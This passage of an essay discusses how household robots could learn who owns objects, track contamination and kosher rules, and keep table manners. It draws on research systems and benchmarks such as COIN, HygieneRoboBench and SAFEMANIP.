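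- If someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the software cuts out of the rule a part that contains the new case and as few forbidden cases as possible.
- If someone states a rule directly, the software first narrows it to fit the permissions it already holds. People leave out details, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it".

If nobody has claimed an object, the system estimates its owner from its position, its colour and when each person last handled it. This should work well for a phone that lies next to a plate and was in the guest's hand a minute ago.

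### What a "don't" reveals

The software can also infer ownership from a prohibition. Suppose the robot is about to bin a mug, and the prior probability that someone owns it is 0.5. One rule forbids anyone to bin owned objects. A separate house rule forbids binning cracked china, and the mug has a 0.4 probability of being cracked, whether or not anyone owns it.

Binning is allowed only if neither rule applies, and the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So the prior probability that binning is forbidden is 0.7. Now somebody says "don't". If the mug has an owner, binning is certainly forbidden, so Bayes' rule gives:

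P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

The "don't" raises the probability that the mug is someone's from 0.5 to about 0.71. It doesn't go higher because the crack might explain the "don't" instead. Without the rule about china, ownership would be the only explanation, so the prior probability that binning is forbidden would be 0.5, and the probability of ownership would rise to 0.5/0.5 = 1.

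That certainty depends on the list of rules being complete and correct. The host might have said "don't" because the mug was full of hot tea, but if no rule mentions tea, the robot will attribute the prohibition to an owner. It can also make the opposite mistake. If someone says "go ahead", the same rule reduces the probability of ownership to 0, although the speaker may be an owner who no longer wants the mug. A better rule would forbid binning owned objects without the owner's consent.

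Tan and colleagues acknowledge that when a "don't" comes as a surprise, the robot may be wrong about who owns the object or about the rules. Ideally the software would weigh both possibilities together, but they had no principled way to say in advance how likely each rule was, so they used a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the software looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its estimates of ownership.

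### How well it learned

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn not to bin anyone's blocks, pick up the second person's blocks or collect red ones. When it received permissions for every block and knew the owners for certain, its rules gave the right answer in 99.5% of cases. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, they were right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The rules learned in such conditions often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, so they might well fail on new objects.

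After learning who owned half the blocks, the robot identified the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. The backward reasoning made no real difference (89.7% with it and 90.4% without), because in this test the robot was told about ownership as well as permissions.

In a more realistic test, the robot started without knowing any rules or who owned what. It had to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, and was corrected after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. That is a big improvement in a simulation, but a household would not put up with a robot that wrongly threw away six things while clearing 20 objects. The robot need not start without rules, however, because someone can tell it not to throw away other people's things.

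The demonstrations on the real Baxter are more revealing. In one, the robot is clearing a workspace when Xuan Tan stops it with "No Baxter, that's mine!" It correctly predicts that the other red objects are Tan's too and leaves them alone. Jake Brawer then arrives and tells it to throw one of them away, but it apologises and refuses. When Brawer claims that the object is exclusively his, the robot accepts this and bins it.

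A thief could deceive the robot with that sentence alone. Tan and colleagues were demonstrating that rules can apply to one owner and not another, so they had no reason to make the robot question claims. Still, a household robot should give a new claim less weight when it contradicts an earlier one, and should require more than a claim before it destroys anything. The system also can't represent borrowing or settle conflicts between norms, and its rules cover only the robot's own actions.

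### Watching for a long time

Newer systems are much better at finding out who owns what, but they offer less guidance on what a robot may do with that information. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, put their software on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and had it learn about ownership just by watching. The robot detects people and objects, matches sightings of the same person or object, and records who did what with which object, where and when. Drinking from a bottle counts as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it or standing near it. When someone asks for "Simba's bottle", a language model looks through these records and must classify the bottle as one person's, shared or unknown.

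In one test, Huber and colleagues used a made-up day in an office, and COOL answered all the ownership questions correctly, but there were only five. A harder test used three hours of a television sitcom, in which people pass things around and change clothes. COOL got 84% of 30 ownership questions right. When the researchers consistently swapped people's identities in half the data, accuracy fell to 50%, which makes sense, because seeing who drinks from a mug doesn't help a robot work out who owns it if the robot mixes those people up.

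In a real office, the system drew on 10 hours of activity by 10 people with 20 objects. The robot Spot then went on errands such as finding Simba's backpack when there was a similar one nearby. It succeeded in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs on each of five kinds of task, one of which was simply going to a named room. Success meant stopping within a metre of the right object. These results show that a robot can find someone's backpack, but they don't show whether it would leave the backpack alone, because Spot never had to pick anything up or decide whether it was allowed to.

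### Asking when unsure

Who uses an object is a poor guide to who owns it when people borrow things. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) developed COIN, a system that deals with this problem by asking questions. They tested it in a simulated home with 34 objects and a family of three (an office worker, a homemaker and a child at primary school). The data covered seven days and 3,425 events.

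For each object, a language model receives the family members' roles and occupations, a summary of who has used the object, and details of nearby and similar objects. It then scores each person from 0 to 1 as a possible owner. These scores aren't real probabilities, so COIN uses a method called conformal prediction to decide which people are plausible owners. The researchers take objects whose owners they know and measure how far each object's highest-scoring true owner falls short of 1. They then choose a margin, q, that covers at least 80% of these shortfalls. If q is 0.3, everyone who scores 0.7 or more is a plausible owner. When the plausible owners' average score is low, the robot asks about the object, usually naming the one or two most likely people.

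This guarantees, with a probability of at least 80%, that the set contains at least one true owner. Hashimoto and colleagues say that the set contains "the true owners" with that probability, but a co-owner of a shared object may be missing, because the margin depends only on the best-scoring true owner.

The table shows the share of objects for which each method identified exactly the right owner or owners. Of the two simple methods, one assigns an object to whoever used it last, and the other to whoever used it most often.

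| Method | Only the owner uses it | Others sometimes borrow it | Several people share it | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last user | 100% | 60.0% | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Most frequent user | 100% | 73.3% | 11.1% | 64.7% |
| COIN, with questions | 98.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.8% |

Hashimoto and colleagues label the last-user method with Tan's name, but that method is much cruder than Tan's system on Baxter, so the table doesn't show that COIN beats Tan's system.

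COIN's high score came mostly from asking questions, an average of 28.4 for 34 objects. Without questions, it got only 57.4% of the objects right, which is worse than assigning each one to its most frequent user. Removing the family's background or the usage records barely changed its accuracy but raised the number of questions to 33.3 or 32.5, respectively, so having each one saved only four or five questions. Inference could also cause errors, as when COIN assigned Tom's cup to Mary because its guesses about different objects had reinforced one another.

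A family might accept 28 questions in the first week if the robot remembers the answers, and it would help to ask at the right time. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot about them in three ways: they decided what to tell it, it questioned them afterwards, or it questioned them during the task through smart glasses that shared their view. Overall workload was about the same in all three. But when the robot asked the questions, people found it easier to keep track of what it still had to learn, and 11 of the 18 liked being asked during the task best. Others found that the questions interrupted them or preferred to answer later. This is modest evidence, because the study had only 18 participants and one task, and it did not test interrupting someone who is talking to guests.

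### Borrowed, shared and abandoned things

Even a robot that always knew who owned an object would have to work out who may do what with it, and for a borrowed object the answer changes over time. Blazsek and Heintz (2025) define ownership as an exclusive right to use something and note that this right can be temporary. By that definition, a host who borrows a neighbour's casserole dish owns it until he has to return it, though most people would say the neighbour still owns it. The robot can avoid this disagreement by recording separately that the host may use the dish this week and that the neighbour decides whether anyone gets rid of it.

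When an object has more than one owner, the robot needs to know how many of them must agree. One owner's permission seems enough for ordinary use, as when either half of a couple asks the robot to make coffee with their machine. Selling the machine or throwing it out should need permission from both, because either would permanently deprive the other owner of it. None of these systems makes that distinction. Tan's can record joint ownership, but that doesn't determine what each owner may authorise.

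Abandoned things are harder, because they can look just like things someone has lost or put down. A crumpled napkin left after dinner is rubbish unless someone has written a phone number on it, and an earring under the table is almost certainly not rubbish. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a case about a jewel found by a chimney sweep's boy, the Court of King's Bench ruled that a finder may keep a thing against everyone except its rightful owner. People's intuitions don't always favor the original owner. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* cites a study in which adults judged that a person who modified an object owned it if he had found it after its owner lost it, but that it belonged to the original owner if he had merely been keeping it.

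*Ownership for and against Control* (2025), a chapter on how ownership can limit an owner's choices, reports that people sometimes regard others as still owning things they no longer want. A robot should look for evidence that the owner has finished with something, not just that she has stopped touching it. If it is unsure, it can put the object in a tray by the door, since keeping something like an earring for a week is little trouble.

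Handling someone's property without being asked does not always wrong the owner. In *Fixing others' property*, Stonehouse told 480 children across five experiments about someone who handled another person's broken object while its owner was away. Three- to five-year-olds said it was good to fix the object but bad to move it. In a later experiment, children accepted repairs more readily than changes that are a matter of taste, such as painting the object a preferred colour. Similarly, if wine is spreading towards the phone, the robot should lift it clear without waiting for permission, but it should not rearrange the guest's handbag to make it tidier.

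### When two people claim the same thing

Two residents may both tell the robot that a blue mug is theirs, and both could easily be sincere. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* (2024) reports experiments with American adults about simple events in which an object might change hands. The participants agreed about some events but had sharply opposed intuitions about others, and they overestimated how many people shared their view. Some seemed to care mainly about what people had intended, and others about who physically had the object. So if one resident says "you gave it to me" and the other says "I only left it in your room", more footage of the mug may not settle who owns it.

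People also disagree about how much ownership should count in a dispute. The Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values* describes a dispute in which a girl is drawing with a boy's crayon and he wants it back. Children aged three to seven mostly sided with the boy, but many adults sided with the girl because she was using it.

When two residents claim the same mug, a household robot has no good reason to decide between them. Treating the mug as jointly owned, as Tan's system does with rival claims, is a decent temporary measure if the robot then does only what both residents accept. It can wash the mug and put it back where it was, but it shouldn't throw the mug away or move it into one resident's room. It should explain these limits to both residents.

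### When the host wants the guest's phone

Suppose the host says, "Put her phone in my study." He owns the robot and may set house rules, but neither gives him a say over the guest's phone. If she is at the table, the robot can ask her, which takes a few seconds and settles the matter. If she isn't, it should leave the phone where it is unless the phone is in danger.

The host has to answer for what his robot does, even if the robot is only a tool, and he would also wrong the guest by carrying the phone himself. People blame owners for harm done by much simpler property as well. In experiments described in *Ownership Rights*, participants blamed a person more for harm done by an object if he owned it, even when he knew no more about the danger than someone who didn't own it. The difference disappeared when the owner wasn't allowed to prevent the harm. *Children hold owners responsible when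 property causes harm* (2018) reports similar judgments in children aged three to seven, who said that owners should apologise even when they didn't believe the owners had let the harm happen.

Refusing outright can also be a mistake, because the host may have a good reason that the robot can't check. For example, the guest may have asked him to keep her phone away from a toddler. Anyone can invent such an explanation, so the robot shouldn't always believe it, but a robot that never does will sometimes be useless and insulting. The best compromise is probably to require stronger evidence for actions that could do more harm. The host's word might be enough for the robot to move the phone to a high shelf in the same room, where the guest will see it. It shouldn't be enough for the robot to hide the phone in the study, and certainly not to wipe it or give it away.

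### The privacy cost of learning what is whose

A robot that learns by watching has to record a lot about people's lives. To establish that a bottle is Simba's, COOL needs records of when and where Simba drank from it, and it identifies people by their faces and bodies. Its software also directs the robot towards rooms where people are likely to be handling things. Huber and colleagues store text and numerical descriptions instead of images, but these can still identify people, so the researchers obtained consent from everyone involved. They say deployments in shared spaces should include consent procedures and limits on what the robot collects, who has access and how long it keeps the data.

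Asking has this problem too. COIN's instructions to the language model include space for a year of usage history and for each person's role and occupation. EgoAsk needs a live view of what its user is looking at, which in a home will often include other people, letters and screens. Ordinary intuitions about property offer little protection against a camera, which records things without touching them. Children in the experiments described in *Ownership Rights* were more likely to require permission for touching or moving a thing than for drawing it or thinking about it.

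Guests fare worst when a robot learns who owns what by watching people. The robot may need days of observation to learn what belongs to the residents, who can agree to this in advance or switch it off. A guest who comes for one evening may not know that the robot is recording, and it will learn little about her things however closely it watches. It would be better for the robot to manage without identifying her.

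A robot clearing a table can often respect people's property without knowing who owns what. It needs to know whose phone it has found only if it has to return the phone or ask for permission. To leave the phone alone, it only has to recognise it and follow a default rule that phones, bags, keys and medicines stay where they are unless someone with a claim to them says otherwise. This rule would leave some clutter behind, and it wouldn't help when a resident says "bring me my cup". For that, a household can label the cups, answer the robot's questions or let it watch, but only watching requires a record of who drank what and when.

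## How clean must a robot be, and by whose standard?

A robot can leave other people's phones alone, but if it leaves a knife that has cut raw chicken on the worktop, somebody may slice bread with it. So hygiene norms often require a robot to act, and how much it must do depends on the norm's purpose. Some norms prevent illness, while others spare people contact with things they find disgusting or impure.

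Disgust and danger often go together, as with rotten meat, but not always. A robot that tracked only germs would scrub plates with a new toilet brush, since it carries no more germs than a new washing-up brush, but few people would want to eat off those plates. If the robot had instead learned only from people's disgust, it would use a knife that someone had wiped after cutting raw chicken, because a wiped knife disgusts nobody, even though it can still make a guest ill.

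In her 1966 book on pollution and taboo, the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that dirt is matter out of place, which would explain the brush. Shoes aren't dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on a dining table. What people call dirty therefore depends on where they think things belong, and that varies from place to place. If she is right, a robot can recognize this kind of dirt only by learning where the household thinks things belong, not by using a better sensor. Her account explains the knife less well, because salmonella makes people ill however they classify it.

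### Spitting at the table

A host can waive the rule about where forks go, but his agreement would not make it acceptable for a robot to wash the plates with the toilet brush. This suggests that norms about disgusting things are not conventions of the same kind.

In *Norms with feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols applied Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules to disgusting breaches of manners, such as spitting at the table. Participants distinguished these from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that people distinguish moral wrongs, including by seriousness. *When sentimental rules collide* (Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, 2011) describes a second experiment by Nichols, in which people who were easily disgusted were significantly more likely than others to call such a breach wrong even if an authority allowed it.

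Nichols concluded that a rule feels moral when it forbids something that already upsets people. Hitting upsets them because they sympathise with the victim, and spitting because it is disgusting. *On the genealogy of norms* (Nichols, 2002) offers some historical support, finding that sixteenth-century etiquette rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to survive than other rules of the time.

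Royzman and colleagues doubt that disgust explains such moral judgments. In an earlier study, Royzman and two co-authors found that students who treated spitting at dinner as a moral matter were generally those who thought it harmed someone, and that disgust didn't predict their answers. The 2011 paper adds three studies of dilemmas in which only a disgusting, taboo act could save a relative from serious harm. Participants' choices depended on how they weighed the drawbacks of each option, and their emotions did little to predict what they chose.

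Another weakness of Nichols's second experiment is that the easily disgusted participants may have been harsh judges in general. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that easily disgusted people also judge other people's competence, imprudent acts and works of art more extremely, and that sensitivity to many other feelings predicts moral judgements too.

The disagreement matters for a robot that cleans the toilet, sterilises its gripper and then tosses the salad. If people object because they expect harm, evidence that the gripper was sterilised should satisfy them. If disgust itself makes the act seem wrong, evidence won't help much, and the robot needs a separate gripper for the bathroom. These experiments were all about human conduct, so they can't settle how people would respond to a robot. A second gripper seems worth having anyway, since it costs little compared with a robot that people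 won't allow to prepare food.

### From tray to gripper to spoon

To prevent illness, a robot has to keep track of things it can't see. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HygieneRoboBench*, give an example with a two-armed robot whose grippers have washable, replaceable contact pads:

1. The left gripper touches a contaminated tray and picks up the contamination.
2. The left gripper then takes hold of a spoon, which contaminates the handle.
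3. The robot washes both grippers. They are now clean, but the spoon isn't.
4. In an unexpected handover, the right gripper touches the spoon and becomes contaminated.
5. The robot had planned to arrange fruit with its right gripper. It must now wash or replace that gripper's pad before it continues.

A photograph taken just before the robot reaches for the fruit would show a spoon, two grippers and some fruit. It would look the same if the tray had been clean all along and the robot could carry on. The right action therefore depends on what has touched what, and in which order. If the spoon is contaminated, washing the gripper removes the contamination from it only if the robot washes after touching the spoon.

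The remedy is to log each contact and each wash. Software then starts from what was contaminated at the beginning and replays the log in order, applying rules about how contamination spreads and what removes it, to work out what is contaminated now. At our dinner, if the robot picked up the chicken knife with a gripper that had touched the meat, the replay would show that the knife's handle is as suspect as its blade.

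The record also has to include the kind of contamination, because each kind needs its own treatment. Thorough cooking kills salmonella but doesn't make food safe for someone with a peanut allergy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the language models that Chen and colleagues tested, failed on an allergen while putting away leftovers. It put everything in the right place, but it lifted a food container that was supposed to stay free of peanut with a gripper that had picked up peanut residue from a shared handle.

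### How well planners keep track

HygieneRoboBench contains 624 cases in 134 families of related tasks, including preparing food, clearing dishes, doing laundry and looking after pets. Chen and colleagues adapted the tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of everyday activities for simulated robots, and based the hygiene rules on published studies and public-health guidance. Each planner receives a request in ordinary language, the current positions of objects, a complete log of past contacts, the rules, the remaining time and supplies, and the user's priorities. It must return a timed plan for both grippers or report that no safe plan exists, which is the correct answer in 20 cases.

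Five of the seven planners are language models that write the whole plan themselves. The other two hand the planning to CP-SAT, a program that searches for the best solution to a set of constraints. One of them, Rule-SAT, uses fixed rules to interpret the request. The other is Chen and colleagues' own planner, Hygiene-NSP, which works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reads the request and lists the goals, objects and time requirements.
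2. A conventional program turns these into constraints, using the shared hygiene rules.
3. The software replays the contact log to work out what is contaminated.
4. CP-SAT chooses the cleaning and the household actions together, so that washing a gripper doesn't use up water the task needs later.

After an unexpected contact, the planner repeats all of this with the updated log. In the table, a planner resolves a case safely if its plan meets the goal and breaks no rule, or if it correctly reports that no safe plan exists. A plan is invalid if it fails on hygiene, timing, supplies or the goal.

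| Planner | Resolved safely | Resolved safely at the lowest cost | Invalid plans (of 624) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene-NSP | 94.4% | 90.4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.7% | 75.0% | 48 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.7% | 86.1% | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.5% | 76.9% | 108 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 57.2% | 163 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46.6% | 37.0% | 194 |
| Rule-SAT | 30.9% | 30.0% | 4 |

The most useful comparison is with GPT-5.6-Sol, which is also the language model inside Hygiene-NSP. On its own, it produced an invalid plan in about one case in six. Hygiene-NSP, which uses it only to interpret the request and leaves the bookkeeping to other software, produced none. Rule-SAT, which has the same solver but no language model, returned no plan in 415 cases, so the bookkeeping isn't enough by itself. In all 35 of its failures, Hygiene-NSP either found no plan or wrongly reported that none existed. Such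 failures are much less of a problem in a kitchen, where the robot can stop and ask for help, than a plan that leads it to serve the contaminated fruit.

Hygiene-NSP's lead over the best language models is smaller than it looks from the top of the table. On dishes and dining, the category closest to clearing up after dinner, it resolved 89.9% of cases safely, compared with 88.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 87.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini did better than Hygiene-NSP on cleaning and laundry. It also did better after unexpected contacts that mattered to the task, by 92% to 90%, but that is a difference of only one case in 50.

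Chen and colleagues also checked that the contact log matters in their cases. They took plans that had been safe and as efficient as possible, and replayed them in the same scene with a different history. None of the 1,699 plans remained both safe and maximally efficient when the difference was relevant to the task, while all 1,288 replays with an irrelevant difference gave the same result as before.

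These scores measure planning with perfect information. A real robot would have to detect that its gripper had brushed against the tray, and Hygiene-NSP can't replay a contact that nobody recorded. The planners also receive the same rules that determine whether a plan counts as safe, so the test can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

### When the robot actually moves

A safe plan can still go wrong in execution. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, monitored the movements of simulated robots under the control of seven recent models, checking rules about collisions, dropped objects, spills and hygiene. The hygiene rule is that a robot that has touched raw food must not go on to touch clean things until someone or something has sanitised it. In a logic for describing sequences of events, it looks roughly like this:

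Always (R → ((not C until S) or always not C))

Here R means that the robot has touched something raw or contaminated, C that it is touching something clean, and S that it has been sanitised. The last part covers a robot that never touches anything clean again, which has done nothing wrong even if it never washes.

The monitor represents contamination as spots that stay on a surface as it moves. Contact can carry a spot from raw meat to a chopping board and from the board to a plate. The monitor counts only contact that lasts longer than a second, so that it ignores brief grazes. Huang and colleagues based that limit on how long contacts in their data usually lasted. Bacteria can transfer much faster, so a household robot would need a shorter limit for raw chicken.

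The monitor recorded between 1.15 and 1.96 hygiene violations each time the rule applied. Many of the kitchen tasks begin with raw food already touching boards and plates, and the robot cannot sanitise anything in the simulator, so a robot that does exactly what the task requires will often break the rule. Huang and colleagues attribute these numbers to the tasks rather than to the control models.

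Their broader results, which combine hygiene with other kinds of safety, are more informative. Three training methods for the same model raised its success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. So the robot got better at chores without becoming more careful in situations that called for care.

Telling the robot to be careful didn't help much either. In an exploratory test, a control model completed 43.9% of its tasks with ordinary instructions and broke at least one rule in 71.8% of attempts. Huang and colleagues then added a long prompt that put safety above success and warned against touching clean things after raw ones. The share of attempts with a violation fell only to 65.1%, while the success rate fell to 6.9%.

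### What the law requires of a restaurant

Government helps decide how clean a restaurant must be. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a model Food Code of controls for reducing foodborne illness in shops, restaurants and other food businesses, which has no force until a state or local authority adopts it. The FDA released a new edition on 17 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes 2026 Food Code* (2026). Two weeks later, DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026) counted 21 states that had adopted the previous edition, from 2022.

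The requirements are specific enough for an inspector to check. In its study of retail food safety, the FDA (2026) checks whether staff protect food from cross-contamination, clean and sanitise the surfaces it touches, and discard refrigerated ready-to-eat food within seven days of preparing or opening it. An FDA inspection guide (2022) lists contaminated equipment and poor personal hygiene among the five risk factors it links to outbreaks. The Code also distinguishes sanitising from disinfecting. Under wording reproduced by IDDBA, a trade association for dairies, delis and bakeries, a business must disinfect equipment and utensils when the available sanitisers don't control the germs in question.

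A robot fits awkwardly into a food safety code. In the FDA's *1997 Food Code* (1997), an "employee" is a person, while "equipment" is an article such as a slicer, a dishwasher or a vending machine. On that wording, a robot cook is equipment and its gripper is a surface to be kept clean, so rules for employees wouldn't apply to it. In Oregon, for example, managers must make sure that employees don't touch ready-to-eat food with bare hands, according to the Oregon Health Authority (2025). That rule wouldn't cover a gripper, even though a gripper, unlike a slicer, can touch a bin lid and then a sandwich, as a hand can. Regulators could apply the rules for hands to any machine that moves between tasks as a worker does.

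Health inspectors don't check private dinners. The host may keep leftovers for nine days, taste the sauce and put the spoon back, or let the cat walk across the worktop. The law leaves these things to him mainly because policing home kitchens would be intrusive and unworkable, so the lack of regulation is no evidence that they are safe. A guest can get just as ill as a restaurant customer and has the same claim to safe food.

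A manufacturer could reasonably start with the Food Code's rules on raw food, clean surfaces and storage times. These rules are public, experts revise them regularly, and they were written for people who cook for strangers. A family doesn't need the written food-safety plans and sanitiser test kits, which restaurants need partly so that an inspector can see what happened between visits.

### Two sets of spoons

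Some kitchen rules have little to do with germs. Jewish dietary law forbids mixing meat with milk, so many observant households keep separate pots, dishes and cutlery for each. If a robot stirs a hot meat stew with a dairy spoon, nobody will fall ill, but the household may no longer be able to use the spoon.

A robot can follow the rule separating meat from dairy with much the same software that tracks contamination. It would record contact with meat or dairy as it records contact with peanut residue, then use those records to trace what touched what. Religious traditions have long traced such chains of contact. In Leviticus 15, ritual impurity passes from a person to a bed, and from the bed to anyone who touches it.

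The rules for transfer and treatment have to come from the tradition, though, because they don't closely follow the risk from germs. As many observant Jews understand the dietary law, heat matters greatly, so a cold, clean dairy spoon that briefly touches cold meat may need only a wash. After hot contact, ordinary washing isn't enough. Boiling water can restore many metal utensils, but usually not china. Authorities differ on the details, and a family may follow its own rabbi. A robot that sterilised the spoon and returned it to the dairy drawer would meet the Food Code's standards but leave the kitchen unfit by the family's rules.

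People can believe that a rule prevents a terrible harm even if it has no basis in fact, so calling such rules mere preferences doesn't justify having a robot ignore them. Royzman and colleagues discuss research among Brahmins in Orissa, India, who judged it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken shortly after his father's death. Many believed that the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation. A later researcher asked Hindu priests to suppose that the living can't affect the souls of the dead. Those who were willing to do so tended to stop calling the act wrong.

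The robot doesn't have to decide whether the residents are right. The spoons are theirs, the rule barely inconveniences anyone else, and breaking it takes away something that matters a great deal to them. That is reason enough to treat the rule as binding in that kitchen, even when doing so slows the washing-up. For the same reasons, one resident shouldn't be able to waive it for the others. If a husband who doesn't care tells the robot to use any spoon, his wife still has to eat from the pot. A guest who keeps kosher or is vegetarian is similarly entitled to know the truth about what touched her food, whatever the host thinks of her reasons.

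Purity rules lose this protection when they are directed at people. A family might tell the robot to keep a separate cup for the cleaner because they think someone of her caste pollutes what she drinks from. Washing the cup twice would do her no harm, but by setting it apart the family tells her that she is unclean. Owning the cups doesn't entitle them to treat her that way, and a manufacturer shouldn't build a robot that helps them do it.

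### The price of washing everything

A robot that washed its grippers after every contact would not have to track most contamination, but it would take far longer to clear the table and use a great deal of water. Chen and colleagues count ten things against a plan: water, cleaning agent, disinfectant, replacement parts, discarded items, solid waste, energy, wear on tools, the robot's working time and the total time until the job is finished.

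Each user ranks the resources a plan uses, such as water and time. The second resource matters only when plans use the same amount of the first, so if water comes first, a plan that uses one unit of water and takes 30 minutes beats a plan that uses two units and takes 10. In the example of the spoon and the fruit, Hygiene-NSP washed the gripper's pad under one ranking and replaced it under another, and each choice was the best available under its ranking.

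Over-cleaning explains part of the gap between the two percentages in the table. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash returned 98 plans that were safe but used more resources than necessary. In 41 of them, the highest-ranked resource it wasted was water or replacement parts. Other plans wasted only time. When making hot cocoa, for instance, DeepSeek set out the marshmallows only after pouring the drink and took 19 units of time. Hygiene-NSP set them out while the cocoa was cooking and finished in 13.

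A strict ranking is easy to compute but doesn't match how people usually think about chores. Hardly anyone would wait 20 more minutes to save a cupful of water, even if they cared more about water than time. For a household, set trade-off rates would probably work better, such as one extra minute for each litre saved.

### Who may settle for less

In HygieneRoboBench, users can choose between water and spare parts, but they can't accept contamination in exchange for a faster plan. Hygiene rules determine which plans are allowed, and resource use only ranks those plans. This is right for a kitchen that feeds other people, but too rigid for someone eating alone, who may sensibly eat toast off yesterday's plate.

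The right standard depends on who is eating, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose washing a knife takes one minute, and a person with food poisoning loses three days, or 4,320 minutes. For one person, washing is worthwhile if the chance of illness from the unwashed knife is more than 1 in 4,320. If six people will eat the salad, each with the same chance of falling ill, the threshold drops to 1 in 25,920. Raw chicken juice on the knife very probably puts the risk above both thresholds. If the knife has cut only bread, the risk is below both, but the robot should still wash it if one of the six has coeliac disease, whatever the average risk.

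The calculation treats a guest's illness as only a larger loss to the host. But an adult who skips the washing to save a minute when he eats alone risks only his own health, whereas doing so for a guest puts her at risk, usually without her knowledge. He could tell her that the salad knife had been used on the chicken and let her choose, but few hosts would. So the robot shouldn't let the host accept the risk on her behalf.

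Children can't accept the risk for themselves, so their parents have to decide for them. Parents can let a toddler eat a biscuit off the floor, and a robot that snatched it away would be insufferable. But their discretion doesn't extend to raw chicken, which can put a small child in hospital, and saving a minute doesn't justify that risk.

People can more freely agree to set aside norms based only on disgust. If everyone at the table is happy to share a spoon or finish one another's wine, the robot has no reason to insist on clean spoons and glasses. But it needs everyone's agreement, because the person who minds most is often the least willing to say so in company. Putting out clean spoons for everyone takes little effort, so the robot can do it without asking and spare that person the embarrassment of objecting.

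A household could let the robot follow a lower standard on ordinary days, when only residents who have agreed to it will be eating. The robot would still have to keep the contact log, because a sponge that wiped up chicken juice under the lower standard on Thursday may still be by the sink when guests arrive on Saturday.

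## Which manners should a robot keep, and may it ask for manners in return?

Rudeness mostly hurts people who notice it, whereas a dirty knife can make a guest ill even if nobody notices. How people interpret a robot's behavior therefore matters more for its manners than for its hygiene. Some rules of etiquette protect things people need no matter who serves them, such as room to move or the chance to finish a story. Others express one person's regard for another, and it is less obvious why a robot should follow those. We can sort these rules by asking what each one does for the people at the table and whether it would still do that if a robot followed it.

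### Robotiquette

Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studied home robots at the University of Hertfordshire in England, did much to develop the idea of manners designed for robots. In *Socially intelligent robots* (2007), she used the word "robotiquette" for social rules that would make a robot's behaviour comfortable and acceptable to people. She told BBC News Online that she wanted robots "to treat humans as human beings, and not like other robots". She also pointed out that people's preferences and cultures differ, which suggests that no single code will suit everyone.

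The university's Robot House let researchers study robots in a home instead of a laboratory. *Artists as HRI pioneers* (Lehmann, Walters and colleagues, 2013) describes how two professional artists lived there full-time and spent a week continuously with various robots and sensors. They were presumably Anna Dumitriu and Alex May, whom Goldsmiths' *My Robot Companion (HARR1)* identifies as artists in residence in the computer science department. The researchers wanted people like them to help design how the robots looked and behaved.

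Koay, Walters and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Robot Etiquette*, used the artists' feedback to refine a scenario for a home companion robot. They were interested in "passive" behaviours that could accompany the robot's active ones and make it more considerate. These are useful to study because a robot still takes up space in the home after it finishes its chores.

Two artists may find a problem that laboratory researchers missed, but they can't show how many other people would mind it. In *Views from Within a Narrative*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2014) had twelve people interact with robots in the house once a week for ten weeks, in sessions framed by stories. This is closer to the longer studies that Arnold and Scheutz later called for. But the participants could go home after each session, unlike a resident who has to live with a robot that always stands in the wrong place.

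### Keeping out of the way

People expect a waiter not to loom over them, reach across their plates or block the door. They need room to move, and they want to know when someone is behind them with hot soup. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a robot. A humanoid robot is heavy, and guests can't always tell from its cameras whether it has seen them, the way they can from a waiter's glance. In another paper, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues cite a workplace study in which people felt annoyed and uncomfortable when they had to negotiate space with a robot.

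So the robot's version of this rule should make its movements easy to predict. It could slow down well before it reaches the table and approach from where the guest can see it. If it has to come from behind, it could say "behind you", as cooks do in busy kitchens.

The best angle of approach may depend on how people see the robot. In research at Hertfordshire, people who expected a robot to be roughly a social equal preferred it to approach from the front, while those who saw it more as a tool preferred a less obtrusive angle. Most guests probably see a robot clearing plates as more of a tool, so it should approach from the side, and not between two people who are talking.

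### When to interrupt

Microsoft's animated paperclip, Clippy, became notorious for offering help that nobody asked for. Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant* quotes the researcher Clifford Nass, who judged Clippy as if it were a person and found it "utterly clueless and oblivious to the appropriate ways to treat people". A household robot that behaved this way could be worse, because people can't minimise it as they would a window on a screen.

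The rule against interrupting protects the speaker's train of thought and the listeners' attention. It also stops people from treating their own business as more important than the speaker's. The first purpose applies fully to a robot, but the second hardly applies because a robot has no business of its own. If anything, this gives it less excuse to interrupt than a guest, who may have something to add to the conversation.

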